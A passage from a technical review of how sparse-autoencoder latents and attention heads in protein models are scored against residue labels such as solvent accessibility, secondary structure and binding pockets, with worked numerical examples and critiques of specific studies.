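The Shrake–Rupley algorithm approximates this with points. It surrounds each atom with a sphere whose radius is the atom's own radius plus 1.4 Å, and spreads points evenly over it, often about 100. A point is free if it lies outside the enlarged spheres of all the other atoms. The atom's accessible area is then

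A = 4π(r + 1.4)² × (free points / all points).

Adding the 1.4 Å radius of a water probe to a carbon atom's radius of 1.7 Å gives a sphere with an area of 121 Å². If 25 of 100 points spread evenly over this sphere lie outside the spheres of all other atoms, the carbon's accessible area is about 30 Å². A residue's accessible area is the sum of its atoms' accessible areas.

Raw areas are hard to compare because amino acids differ in size. Relative solvent accessibility (RSA) is a residue's area divided by the largest area its amino-acid type can have. A common set of maxima comes from Tien, Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Maximum Allowed Solvent Accessibilities of Residues in Proteins*. They modelled each amino acid between two glycines, varied the backbone angles and took the largest area they found. The maxima range from 104 Å² for glycine to 285 Å² for tryptophan. Dividing DSSP's areas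 for 3kew by these maxima gives the following values.

| Residue | 1 L | 2 T | 3 K | 4 L | 5 Y | 6 Y | 7 E | 8 D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (Å²) | 119 | 66 | 66 | 23 | 2 | 39 | 138 | 57 |
| Maximum (Å²) | 201 | 172 | 236 | 201 | 263 | 263 | 223 | 193 |
| RSA | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Residues 2 and 3 have the same exposed area, but that area is more than a third of the threonine's possible surface and only slightly more than a quarter of the larger lysine's. A latent that fires on large amino acids can correlate with raw area just because they have more surface to expose, so RSA is the better label.

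Studies usually call a residue buried if its RSA is below 0.20 or 0.25. Residues 4, 5 and 6 are buried here at both cutoffs. A tyrosine with 60 Å² exposed has an RSA of 0.23, so it would count as buried only at the 0.25 cutoff. It is worth scoring a latent at both cutoffs or correlating its values with RSA directly.

The share of buried residues grows with a protein's size, unlike the share of pairs in contact. If a protein is roughly a sphere in which each residue fills 135 Å³, and residues more than 5 Å below the surface count as buried, about 29% of residues are buried in a protein of 100 residues and 49% in one of 400. A precision of 0.6 would be about twice chance in the first protein and only slightly above chance in the second.

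### One residue, alone and in a complex

The accessible area also depends on which atoms the program is given. For example, a leucine at the interface between two chains might have an accessible area of 90 Å² when the program is given only its own chain, but 20 Å² when it is given the whole complex, because the partner chain covers the rest.

| | Chain alone | In the complex |
|---|---|---|
| Free points on one of its carbon atoms (of 100) | 40 | 8 |
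| Area of that atom | 48 Å² | 10 Å² |
| Area of the whole leucine | 90 Å² | 20 Å² |
| RSA | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Label at a cutoff of 0.25 | Exposed | Buried |

The same residue can be labelled buried in the complex and exposed in the single chain. If the protein works as a complex, evolution has kept a water-repelling amino acid at that position because it is usually covered. A latent that tracks burial may well fire there, and scoring it against single-chain labels would count the firing as an error.

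For solved structures, it is better to compute areas from the biological assembly. A cautious scorer can compute them both ways and mask the residues whose label changes. Standard AlphaFold entries give only the first column of the table. DSSP can supply the areas, but according to PDB-REDO it omits them from its newer mmCIF output unless the user switches them on.

### Helix and strand latents in RFdiffusion

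Vig and colleagues found that the attention of TapeBert's heads to helices, strands and turns is spread fairly evenly across layers, unlike their attention to contacts.

*FoldSAE* (Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues, 2025) looked for secondary structure in the latents of RFdiffusion, a model that designs new protein backbones. RFdiffusion starts from random positions and removes the noise gradually, passing the structure through 36 blocks at each step. The result has backbone atoms but no amino-acid types, which a separate model chooses afterwards.

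To choose a block for the SAE, Szymczak and colleagues disabled RFdiffusion's blocks one at a time, replacing each block's output with that of the block before it. With block main_04 disabled, RFdiffusion could no longer make alpha helices, and the surface areas of its designs changed more than when any other block was disabled. They then trained an SAE on main_04's activations from 1,200 generated backbones. The SAE keeps the 64 largest latents for each residue, sets the rest to zero, and reproduces 99.1% of the variance in the activations.

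They then generated 10,000 more proteins and labelled every residue of the finished backbones, using STRIDE for secondary structure and the Shrake–Rupley algorithm for solvent-accessible area. For each label, they fitted a logistic regression on all of a residue's latents. This resembles the regression that combines attention heads into a contact map, with latents in place of heads.

| Label | AUROC |
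|---|---|
| Helix, against everything else | 0.941 |
| Strand, against everything else | 0.933 |
| Accessible area in the top quarter | 0.818 |
| Accessible area in the bottom quarter | 0.789 |

These scores pool every generation step, including early ones when the structure is still mostly noise. The labels describe the finished backbone, so the regressions partly measure how early RFdiffusion determines the shape of each residue. They don't test agreement with natural proteins, because the latents and the structures come from the same model.

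As with the regression over attention heads, these scores don't show that any single latent detects helices. But many latents with a large positive regression weight for helix have a large negative weight for strand, so these latents help to separate the two shapes. Szymczak and colleagues selected latents whose weights were large in both regressions and had opposite signs.

They tested the selected latents by steering, or changing them while the model runs. To increase helix, they multiplied the latents that favour helix by 1 + λ and those that oppose it by 1 − λ, but only at residues that the regression did not already classify as helix. The share of helix rose steadily with λ, and the same procedure worked for strands. Beyond a strength of about 0.4 in either direction, fewer designs succeeded. These changes in structure are good evidence that the selected latents, as a group, influence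 secondary structure as well as correlating with it.

The result for accessible area needs more careful interpretation. RFdiffusion's backbones have no side chains, so the area is that of a bare backbone, and Szymczak and colleagues say the estimates would benefit from full atomic detail. The turns of a helix also pack against each other, while an extended strand leaves more of its backbone exposed unless another strand covers it. Some of the latents that predict area may therefore do so only because they track helices and strands. Scoring them separately within helices and within strands would show how much of the 0.818 depends on this difference.

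Steering towards more solvent exposure worked better than steering towards less. Szymczak and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consists of compact folded proteins whose exposure cannot be reduced much further.

One advantage of having no amino acids in RFdiffusion's input is that a latent can't match a structural label merely by encoding amino acid identity, which is the first explanation to suspect in a protein language model.

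### Burial or hydrophobicity

Hydrophobic (water-repelling) amino acids such as leucine and valine are usually buried, so a latent that tracks hydrophobicity will also correlate with burial. It is difficult to tell which of the two a latent tracks, even by changing the latent and observing the structure.

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) carried out such an experiment on ESMFold in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, which also scores latents against database annotations and contact maps. They trained SAEs on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 that supplies ESMFold's input, including a Matryoshka SAE, which divides its latents into nested groups and requires each group to reconstruct the activations on its own. This pushes broad properties into the first group. They found that one of the roughly 20 latents in this group correlates strongly with the residue's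 hydrophobicity.

ESMFold normally reads activations from every layer of ESM-2. Parsan and colleagues removed the activations from all layers except layer 36, the last. On 17 test proteins, the average error of the predicted backbone was 2.9 Å with only layer 36, 3.1 Å with all layers, and 15.1 Å with none.

They then subtracted a multiple of the latent's direction from the layer-36 activations for myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. ESMFold still received myoglobin's true sequence. The predicted accessible area rose 31.5%, from 8,370 to 11,009 Å², and the backbone moved by 2.8 Å on average.

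Turning the latent down exposes the protein, which would happen whether the latent encoded burial or amino-acid type. If the altered activations at a leucine resemble those of a hydrophilic amino acid, ESMFold may place that residue on the outside. Parsan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, suggesting that ESMFold responds to the sequence implied by the altered activations even when it also has the correct one.

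The choice of layer supports that reading. ESM-2 computes its amino-acid probabilities from layer 36, so directions that separate hydrophobic from hydrophilic amino acids should be prominent there. Steering did shift the model's predictions towards hydrophilic amino acids.

The control experiments also give little support for the burial interpretation. Pushing the latent the other way made the predicted sequence much more hydrophobic but did not make the protein more compact. Its surface area changed by 3% or less at moderate strengths and rose by 16% at the highest. A folded protein has little room to shrink, so the lack of a decrease is weak evidence. The 16% rise suggests that a strong push in either direction can disturb the fold.

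A second set of runs gave much larger increases for the original direction, between 113% and 137%, with the largest at the middle of the three strengths. These runs probably folded the altered sequences, since Parsan and colleagues report that folding them exposes more surface than steering alone. An increase of 137% would bring the area to about 19,800 Å², which suggests that the protein has largely unfolded. Four randomly chosen latents changed the area by about 0.5% at most, so the effect is specific to the chosen latent. It may not be specific to burial, however, and all of these results come from a single protein.

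A scorer has to hold the amino-acid type fixed to separate the two explanations. In a made-up set of 800 residues, half are buried and half are hydrophobic. Latent A fires on every hydrophobic residue. Latent B fires on 75% of buried residues and 25% of exposed ones, whatever their type.

| Residues | Number | Latent A fires on | Latent B fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobic, buried | 300 | 300 | 225 |
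| Hydrophobic, exposed | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Other, buried | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Other, exposed | 300 | 0 | 75 |

Each latent fires on 400 residues, 300 of them buried, and has a precision and a recall of 0.75 for burial, against a base rate of 0.5. But latent A fires on every hydrophobic residue, buried or exposed, while latent B fires on 75% of the buried hydrophobic residues and 25% of the exposed ones.

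In real data, "hydrophobic" is too broad a group, because alanine and leucine differ in how often they are buried. A better test compares buried and exposed residues of the same amino acid, such as leucine or valine, and averages the results across amino acids. For Parsan and colleagues' latent, this would require only a set of structures and one pass of ESM-2 per protein. If the latent had about the same value on buried and exposed leucines, it would be a hydrophobicity latent, and the change in myoglobin's surface would follow from that.

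If the value did differ, the latent would contain information beyond the amino acid at its own position, though that information would still have to come from the rest of the sequence. For example, a helix on a protein's surface often has a hydrophobic residue every three or four places, on the side that faces the interior. A latent could respond to that spacing and separate buried leucines from exposed ones quite well. Comparing buried and exposed leucines that have similar neighbours would show whether the value still differs once the spacing is accounted for.

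The steering experiment needs a comparison with a simple supervised probe, which Parsan and colleagues acknowledge might produce the same effect. One version would take the average layer-36 activation over hydrophobic residues, subtract the average over the other residues, and steer myoglobin along that direction by the same amount. If its surface also grew by about 30%, there would be no reason to think the latent represents anything more than hydrophobicity.

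## Binding pockets

Most proteins work by binding something, such as a metal ion, a cofactor, a drug or a stretch of DNA. The residues that touch this ligand, or could hold it, form the binding pocket. A pocket label is a yes or no for each residue, like a helix label, but it can't be determined from coordinates alone. Whoever makes the labels has to decide which molecules count as ligands, how close a residue must be to one, and how to label a pocket that was empty when researchers solved the structure.

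### Where pocket labels come from

The most direct method takes a solved structure with a ligand in it and measures distances:

yᵢ = 1 if the smallest distance between residue i and the ligand is below 4.5 Å, otherwise 0.

A distance rule labels a residue as part of the pocket if any of its heavy atoms lies within a cutoff, commonly 4 to 5 Å, of a heavy atom in the ligand. This rule doesn't distinguish hydrogen bonds from atoms that are merely close together. The program described in *PLIP 2021* classifies contacts by type, such as hydrogen bonds, salt bridges and metal complexes, which helps if a latent responds to only one type.

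A distance rule also counts any molecule in the file as a ligand. According to *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions*, the biological assembly in a PDB entry keeps additives from purification and crystallisation. Glycerol, a common additive, often sits in a surface dip where nothing binds in the cell. The rule then labels the residues around it as a pocket.

Site records can be used without a distance calculation. UniProt lists active-site residues, which take part in catalysis, separately from binding-site residues. Older PDB entries have site records too. Curators tend to record residues with a known role, so a residue that only lines the pocket may have no label. They also copy some annotations from one protein to its relatives, so not every record is based on an experiment on the protein it describes.

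BioLiP is a curated set of ligand contacts from the PDB, meant to exclude additives. Under its current rules, described in *BioLiP2* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), two heavy atoms are in contact if the distance between them is at most the sum of their van der Waals radii (roughly, the atoms' sizes) plus 0.5 Å. A residue needs at least two such contacts with the ligand to count as part of the pocket. The limit for two carbon atoms is about 3.9 Å, so a leucine whose nearest carbon is 4.2 Å from a carbon in the drug is in the pocket under a 4.5 Å cutoff but outside it in BioLiP2.

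BioLiP2 filters out additives using a list of 463 suspect molecules. It discards a listed molecule that appears more than 15 times in the structure or touches only two consecutive residues. Otherwise, a script keeps the molecule only if its name appears in the title or abstract of the paper that reported the structure. For example, the script would keep glycerol in a structure from a paper about glycerol kinase, the enzyme that acts on glycerol. The filter will discard a real ligand on the list if its name is missing from the title and abstract.

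BioLiP2 had 781,684 interactions in 2023, and the website of BioLiP now offers 903,398. Metal ions made up about 22% of the 2023 total. (The paper prints 45%, apparently because it divided by the number of protein chains.)

BioLiP2 handles each chain separately and requires a site to have at least two residues from one chain. In the common hexameric form of insulin, three copies of the same histidine, each from a different chain, hold a zinc ion, so this rule would probably drop that site. Q-BioLiP is an alternative that works from whole assemblies. In its January 2026 release, 53% of the protein structures with ligands contain more than one chain.

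Pocket predictors don't need a ligand bound in the structure. fpocket finds spheres that touch four atoms and contain none. These spheres are small inside the protein and large on flat surfaces, so clusters of medium-sized spheres indicate clefts. P2Rank places points on the protein's surface and uses a classifier, trained on known ligand sites, to score how likely a ligand is to bind at each point. Both can miss a pocket that is closed in the structure, and both report cavities that may never bind a ligand. P2Rank's labels are also predictions from another trained model.

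### Two sets of labels for one enzyme

The enzyme with UniProt identifier C5FUK3 uses a zinc ion to cut other proteins. Lu and colleagues list its annotated active-site residues (Glu432 and His441) and zinc-binding residues (His431, His435, His441 and Cys623), and only His441 is in both sets.

A latent that fires on the three histidines and nothing else gets very different scores:

| Labels | Positive residues | Precision | Recall |
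|---|---|---|---|
| Active site | 432, 441 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Zinc binding | 431, 435, 441, 623 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Either | 431, 432, 435, 441, 623 | 3/3 | 3/5 |

Labels based on distance would differ again. In enzymes of this type, the catalytic glutamate usually holds a water molecule that is bound to the zinc, so the glutamate's nearest oxygen is about 4 Å or a little more from the metal. A 5 Å cutoff would probably include Glu432, but BioLiP2's rule would not. If the structure also contained a drug in the cleft, either rule would add the residues around it, perhaps a dozen or more.

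Looser definitions of a binding pocket include many more residues than the catalytic ones. The full-length form of subtilisin, a protein-cutting enzyme, has 379 residues. Three of them are catalytic, but 17% of the chain, about 64 residues, lies within 10 Å of those three. A latent that fires on exactly the three catalytic residues has a recall of 1 if the pocket is defined as those residues, but 0.05 if it is defined as everything within 10 Å of them. A pocket score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the study used.

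### Why an unlabelled residue may still line a pocket

A missing pocket label often means that nobody has seen a ligand at that residue, whereas a missing helix label means that the residue is not in a helix. The crystal may have contained no ligand, or one that does not bind there. Some pockets also close when empty, so the unbound structure shows no cavity for a predictor to find.

If the missing labels have nothing to do with where the latent fires, the effect on precision is simple:

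measured precision = c × true precision,

where c is the share of true pocket residues that carry a label. A latent with a true precision of 0.8 scores 0.32 if c is 0.4. Recall stays about the same, because the labelled residues are a fair sample of all pocket residues.

Precision and the base rate both shrink by the factor c, so their ratio is unchanged. The ratio is therefore safer to report than precision, but only when c is the same for everything being compared, which it usually isn't. Metals and tightly bound cofactors tend to stay in the crystal, while a substrate may react or drift away, so a latent for metal sites will score higher than an equally good latent for substrate sites.

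Some proteins have no pocket labels at all. *FunFOLD5* (2026) reports that only 13 of 97 targets in the tenth round of CASP had a biologically relevant ligand. If the other 84 have similar pockets and a scorer treats all their residues as negatives, a latent that fires on every pocket residue and nowhere else gets a precision of 0.13. Dropping unlabeled proteins, as Vig and colleagues did, removes most of the problem, but a protein with one recorded site can still have a second, unrecorded one.

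Pooling over entries recovers many of the missing labels. If each entry for a protein independently shows a given pocket residue with probability 0.4, the residue appears in at least one of three entries with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78, and in at least one of five with probability 0.92. The latent above would score 0.63 with three entries and 0.74 with five. Real entries are less independent because one laboratory often solves the same protein's structure many times with similar drugs.

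Binding labels can also be extended to related proteins. *Systematic domain-based aggregation of protein structures* finds domains in 91,063 BioLiP structures using 16,712 family profiles from Pfam, a database of protein domains. A binding residue in one protein then marks a binding position for the whole family. LigASite, a smaller dataset described in *Artificial intelligence in the prediction of protein–ligand interactions*, pairs a bound and an unbound structure for each of 391 non-redundant proteins, so a scorer can take labels from the bound structure and study the empty pocket in the unbound one.

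Distant relatives may bind different ligands, so pooling binding sites over a family also adds false positives. A reasonable compromise is to label a position positive if at least two relatives bind a ligand there and exclude it from scoring if only one does.

### Adding ligands to AlphaFold structures

Without a ligand in the AFDB entry, a scorer cannot measure distances to one. The pocket often still has roughly its bound shape, because many of the structures in AlphaFold's training data contained ligands.

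AlphaFill adds the ligands that AlphaFold structures lack. For each structure, it searches for experimentally solved relatives with at least 25% sequence identity. It aligns the relative to the prediction, refines the fit using the backbone near the ligand, and copies over the ligand's coordinates. A scorer can then apply the usual distance cutoff. Because AlphaFold placed the side chains without the ligand, some will overlap with it or point away from it, so a cutoff of 5 Å is safer than 4 Å.

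Other resources transfer ligands in similar ways. FunFOLD, the method that *FunFOLD5* updates, uses a related protein with a solved structure only if it has a ligand that BioLiP lists as relevant and a TM-score (a measure of fold similarity from 0 to 1) above 0.4. *DrugDomain 2.0* uses AlphaFold predictions to extend its ligand annotations to human drug targets without solved structures.

A transplanted label means that a relative of the protein binds something at this position. Like other pooled labels, it is less reliable when the relative is distant. A protein that has no relative with a solved structure gets no transplanted labels, so its residues should be masked. Running fpocket or P2Rank on the predicted structure instead would label every protein, but it would test a latent against cavities rather than known binding.

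### Attention to binding sites

Vig and colleagues scored attention heads against binding-site annotations from the PDB. As with contacts, the score was a share of each head's strong attention links, here the share in which the residue receiving the attention was in a binding site. Binding sites covered 4.8% of positions.

| Model | Best head | Average head |
|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 48.2% | 13.2% |
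| ProtBert | 50.7% | 16.0% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 45.6% | 15.1% |
| ProtAlbert | 22 heads above 50% | 19.8% |
| ProtXLNet | 15.1% | 6.2% |

The best heads in the three BERT models reach about ten times the base rate. The 22 ProtAlbert heads are less impressive than 22 heads with separate weights would be, because ProtAlbert reuses the same parameters in all 12 layers. Its 768 heads have only 64 distinct sets of weights, and as few as two of those sets could produce all 22.

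Vig and colleagues suggest that binding sites attract attention because evolution conserves them. A conserved site indicates which family the protein belongs to, which helps the model predict hidden residues anywhere in the sequence. The averages fit this explanation, since even a typical head favours binding sites in four of the five models. They would fit equally well if heads favoured conserved residues in general, or particular amino acids that are common in binding sites.

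The counting also overstates the amount of evidence. In HIV-1 protease, most of the attention in TapeBert's head 7-1 goes to one residue, Gly27, which touches the drugs that block the enzyme. If all 99 residues in the chain attended strongly to Gly27, the score would count 99 hits, even though they would all depend on the label of that one residue.

### A binding-site head or a cysteine head

TapeBert's head 11-6 shows that a good score can leave much about a head unexplained. Vig and colleagues report three values for this head in different parts of their paper.

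| Target | Share of the head's attention | Base rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding sites | 49% | 4.8% | 10 |
| Modification sites | 64% | 0.8% | 80 |
| Cysteine | 83.2% | 1.3% | 64 |

(The 49% is presumably the 48.2% above, rounded differently or computed on a different sample.) Modification sites are residues that the cell alters chemically after building the chain. Cysteine often binds metals and iron–sulfur clusters, and its sulfur atom reacts readily, so a head that attended only to cysteines would still attend to binding sites and modification sites.

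Heads that favour particular amino acids are common. TapeBert has a head that gives 98.3% of its attention to proline and another that gives 98.1% to glycine. For 16 of the 20 amino acids, at least one head gives that amino acid more than a quarter of its attention. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) also finds such heads in more recent protein models, mostly in the middle and later layers.

Whether head 11-6 responds to binding depends on a number that the paper does not give, the share b of all cysteines that are in binding sites. If the head picked cysteines without regard to binding, and spread the rest of its attention over other residues at random, its share on binding sites would be

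0.832 × b + 0.168 × (0.048 − 0.013b) / 0.987.

The second term is below 0.01, so the answer depends almost entirely on b. The last column below shows how much more attention an average binding cysteine would have to get than an average cysteine elsewhere to produce the reported 49%.

| Cysteines in binding sites (b) | Share expected from a pure cysteine head | Attention to a binding cysteine, relative to another cysteine |
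|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 12 times |
| 30% | 26% | 3.2 times |
| 58% | 49% | Equal |
| 70% | 59% | 0.6 times |

If 58% of cysteines are in binding sites, a head that attends to all cysteines equally would explain the whole result. Cysteine would then make up about 16% of all binding-site residues, which is high but possible in a dataset rich in metals. If only 30% are in binding sites, the head clearly attends more to binding cysteines than to other cysteines, but by a factor of three rather than the ten in the headline comparison.

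The test should therefore compare only cysteines, measuring the attention that binding and non-binding ones receive, preferably within the same protein. Each cysteine should count once, however many residues attend to it. Vig and colleagues' shuffled null model can't replace this test, because shuffling the weights also removes the preference for cysteine.

The head may do more than recognise cysteine, because it reportedly puts 64% of its attention on modification sites. Modified residues are 0.8% of positions and cysteines 1.3%, so at most 62% of cysteines can be modified. A head that recognised only cysteine could then put at most 0.832 × 0.62, or 51%, of its attention on modification sites. But the cysteine figures come from a different set of proteins. If cysteines were only 1.0% of residues in the modification set, the limit would rise to 67%, and a head that recognised only cysteine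 could reach 64%.

### Catalytic residues in newer models

In *Paying attention to attention*, Nayar, Tartici and Altman (2025) looked for residues that receive attention from the whole protein. They averaged attention across the heads in each layer of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and summed the attention that each residue receives. Sorted from highest to lowest, these sums usually drop steeply and then level off into a long tail. For each protein, they chose the layer with the sharpest corner between the drop and the tail, and called the residues before the corner high-attention sites. Most proteins have fewer than ten of these sites.

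In human trypsin, which digests protein, the method picks residues 59, 142 and 200. Residue 200 is the catalytic serine, and residue 59 is four positions from the catalytic histidine. The results below are for 5,594 proteins with active-site annotations in UniProt.

| Distance to the nearest active-site residue | High-attention sites | Random residues |
|---|---|---|
| Within 4 Å | 17.9% | 0.85% |
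| Within 8 Å | 40.9% | 3.83% |

The distances are between Cα atoms. Neighbours in the chain are 3.8 Å apart, so the first row mostly counts the active-site residue itself and the residues on either side of it. A ratio of 21 is large, but random residues are a weak baseline because most catalytic residues belong to a few amino-acid types, such as histidine, aspartate and serine. It would be fairer to draw random residues of the same types. Conservation alone does not fully explain the result, since 56.5% of the high-attention sites are at positions where no more than half of the relatives share the same amino acid.

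Lu and colleagues tried a harder comparison in RumiFold. For 369 enzymes held out of training, they measured how strongly the model attends to each residue when it answers questions about function, and grouped the residues by the experimentally measured effect of mutating them.

| Effect of the mutation | Mean attention percentile within the protein |
|---|---|
| Abolishes activity | 89th |
| Reduces activity | 81st |
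| No reported effect | 70th |

Experimenters mostly mutate residues they already suspect are important, which probably explains why even residues whose mutation is harmless rank at the 70th percentile. Essential residues rank only 19 points above these, compared with 39 points above the 50th percentile. Lu and colleagues found that attention separates annotated active sites from other residues only about as well as burial does, and burial can be computed without a language model.

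Incomplete labels affect these results too. When RumiFold names the function of subtilisin, two of the three catalytic residues rank second and third for attention out of 379 residues. The top-ranked residue is where the enzyme cuts off its own leading segment. This residue is functionally important, but it would count as an error when scored against active-site labels.

To test whether RumiFold relies on the catalytic residues, Lu and colleagues replaced these residues and two neighbours on each side with alanine in 1,448 enzymes. RumiFold stopped classifying 32% of them as catalytic, compared with 3% when random residues were replaced. Restoring the original internal values at the catalytic residues alone recovered 90% of the lost classifications. The model evidently uses what it computes at these positions, even though attention is a mediocre predictor of where they are.

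### Latents for binding sites

Lu and colleagues also trained SAEs on the values RumiFold stores for each residue, and scored the latents against Swiss-Prot annotations. The table shows how many annotated site types have their own latent.

| SAE trained on | Binding-site types (of 141) | Active-site types (of 69) |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-C, RumiFold's input | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before training on function labels | 32 | 13 |
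| RumiFold after training on function labels | 35 | 19 |

Most of the gain in binding-site latents comes before RumiFold trains on the function labels used in this comparison. Even so, three-quarters of the binding-site types have no latent of their own.

One latent marks the cysteines that hold iron–sulfur clusters, with an F1 of 0.64. Unlike the figures for head 11-6, this score rules out a plain cysteine detector. Because recall can't exceed 1, an ordinary F1 of 0.64 requires a precision of at least 0.64/(2 − 0.64), or 0.47. A latent that fired on every cysteine would reach that precision only if nearly half of all cysteines held iron–sulfur clusters, and far fewer do. Another latent marks cysteines in disulfide bonds, with an F1 of 0.75.

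The highest score, 0.96, is for a latent for histidines that bind ubiquinone, a small molecule that carries electrons. Only a few protein families have such histidines, so this latent may respond to one position in one family rather than to ubiquinone binding in general. Lu and colleagues count missing annotations as negatives and describe all these scores as lower bounds.

Counting latents by their descriptions gives much larger numbers than counting them by their scores. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an SAE with 16,384 latents, for which GPT-5 wrote the descriptions. Of these descriptions, 2,984 are about ligand-binding sites and 1,189 are about catalysis, together a quarter of the total. A description is a hypothesis about what the latent detects, and the latent's precision and recall against ligand contacts still have to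 be measured.

### Allosteric sites

At an allosteric site, binding changes how a distant part of the protein behaves. These sites are harder to label than active sites because a structure shows where a molecule binds but not whether binding has an effect elsewhere. Hunklinger and Ferruz cite work by Kannan and colleagues that predicts allosteric sites from the attention between the active site and distant residues in ESM models. They also cite Karimi and colleagues, who found attention scores inadequate for explaining predictions of how strongly a compound binds.

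*Uncovering the molecular basis of kinase activity and substrate recognition with phospho-PCA* applies a similar method to three kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to proteins. It averages all of ESM-1b's heads and calls a residue a possible allosteric site if its mean attention from the active site exceeds 0.005. A kinase domain has roughly 270 residues, so attention spread evenly would give each about 0.0037. The threshold is only a third higher, so many residues could pass it without any special link to the active site.

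*DeepAllo* (Khokhar, Keskin and Gursoy, 2025) reports an F1 of 89.66% for identifying allosteric pockets. Its predictor combines a language model fine-tuned on known allosteric sites with pocket measurements from fpocket. Because the score reflects both the fine-tuning and the pocket measurements, it doesn't show whether any head or latent in the original language model marks allosteric pockets.

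## Scoring sparse latents against residue labels

Pairing 10,240 SAE latents with a few hundred labels gives millions of possible matches, almost all of them meaningless. Finding the real ones requires searching the pairs with a fixed rule for when a latent counts as firing, then confirming the results on proteins held out of the search.

### Searching for matches and confirming them

Most later studies adapt a procedure from Simon and Zou, who divide each latent's values by its maximum over 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins to put every latent on a scale from 0 to 1. They then count a latent as firing where its value exceeds a threshold, try five thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8), and keep the one with the highest F1 for each label.

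One unusual protein can distort this scale. If a latent usually fires at about 2 but once reaches 20, its usual activations become about 0.1 after the division and exceed only the threshold of 0. AUROC and PR-AUC avoid the problem because they depend only on the order of the values.

Scoring 10,240 latents against 433 labels at five thresholds produces about 22 million scores for each layer of ESM-2 8M. Simon and Zou therefore search on 25,000 proteins and compute the reported F1 on another 25,000, though they split the proteins at random rather than by sequence cluster.

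Searching for the best latent for each label shows whether the model has, say, a zinc-finger latent, while searching for the best label for each latent suggests what that latent responds to. Three latents in ESM-2 8M match the barrel-shaped domain of TonB-dependent receptors, which import nutrients into bacteria, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to these receptors, and the other two fire on beta barrels in general. A search by label keeps only the first, but a search by latent can give all three the same name, which is too narrow for the other two.

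### A latent that marks a tenth of the helix residues

Suppose a set of proteins has 300 residues, 100 of them in helices. A latent fires on 10 helix residues and is zero everywhere else.

| | In a helix | Not in a helix |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 10 | 0 |
| Latent is zero | 90 | 200 |

The next table compares this latent with one that fires equally on every residue, and with one that fires equally on 80 helix residues and 40 others.

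| Latent fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helix residues only | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Every residue | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 80 helix residues and 40 others | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

F1 ranks the latent that fires everywhere, which carries no information, far above the precise latent, which fires only on helix residues. AUROC and PR-AUC rank the precise latent higher, but only by a small margin. Its 90 helix residues with zero activation tie with the 200 residues outside helices, and AUROC counts each tie as half a win. For PR-AUC, precision is 1 over the first tenth of recall and equals the base rate over the rest, which gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.40. Some code instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which would give 0.70 here, with the extra 0.30 being an artefact of the ties.

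All three scores correctly indicate that this latent would make a poor helix detector, but they don't show that it perfectly marks something within helices. Precision and recall should therefore be reported separately alongside any combined score.

Partial latents of this kind may be common. The LessWrong post *Weird Features in Protein LLMs* reports that a protein model's internal vectors along a long helix follow a pattern that repeats every seven residues. If an SAE gave each of the seven positions its own latent, each latent would have a precision of 1, a recall of about 0.14 and an F1 of 0.25, but the seven together would mark every helix residue. The post's evidence is informal, but the example shows how a model could represent helices fully without any single latent scoring well for "helix".

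### Recall by region

Simon and Zou's remedy is to compute precision over residues but recall over annotated regions:

recall = regions with at least one correct firing / all regions.

The latent that marks two positions in tyrosine recombinases now gets a recall of 1 instead of 0.011, because it fires inside the labelled domain of all 45 such proteins in the test set. Its F1 is therefore also 1.

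The modified F1 can differ between two latents whose ordinary scores are the same. If the 100 helix residues above form ten helices of ten residues each, a latent that fires on one residue in each helix and a latent that fires on all ten residues of a single helix both have a plain F1 of 0.18. The modified F1 is 1 for the first latent and 0.18 for the second.

The modified score is designed not to penalize a latent for missing most of each region, but this also lets a latent reach high recall by chance. A latent that fires at random on 20% of residues will fire at least once in a ten-residue helix with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. Its modified F1 is 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold above which Simon and Zou count a match, while its plain F1 is 0.25.

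A more serious problem is that a latent can score well on a long domain without locating it. Suppose a latent fires only on proteins of one family, but at random positions, and the family's domain covers 80% of each chain. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall by region is close to 1, so its modified F1 is about 0.89. A high modified F1 for a domain label is therefore good evidence that the latent identifies the family, but much weaker evidence that it locates the domain.

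### InterPLM's results

With this score, Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 matches above 0.5 per layer in ESM-2 8M, covering 143 of the 433 labels. The model's original units gave at most 46 per layer, covering 15 labels. SAEs trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights gave none.

The paper describes the 2,548 as latents, but the methods section counts pairs of a latent and a label, and one latent can match several labels. That would explain why Simon and Zou also say that Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of latents, when 2,548 would be 25% of 10,240. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309, probably from the journal version.)

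Simon and Zou also tested for structure without labels. In each protein, they found the residue where a latent was highest, then averaged the latent's values over the residues within 6 Å of it in the AlphaFold structure. They compared this average with the average after shuffling the values, across up to 100 proteins. A second average, over the two positions on either side in the chain, measured clustering along the sequence.

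A latent can pass the 6 Å test without linking residues that are far apart in the sequence. If the distances are between Cα atoms, the sphere around a residue in the middle of a helix includes the three residues on either side, so a latent that fires along short stretches of helix would look structural. Simon and Zou partly allow for this by comparing the sizes of the two effects, but excluding residues close in sequence would be cleaner.

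### Structural labels and curated ones

Many of the labels in these searches don't come from coordinates.

| Label | Where it comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Helix, strand, turn | Solved structures | Structural |
| Backbone shape, number of nearby residues | Solved or predicted structures | Structural |
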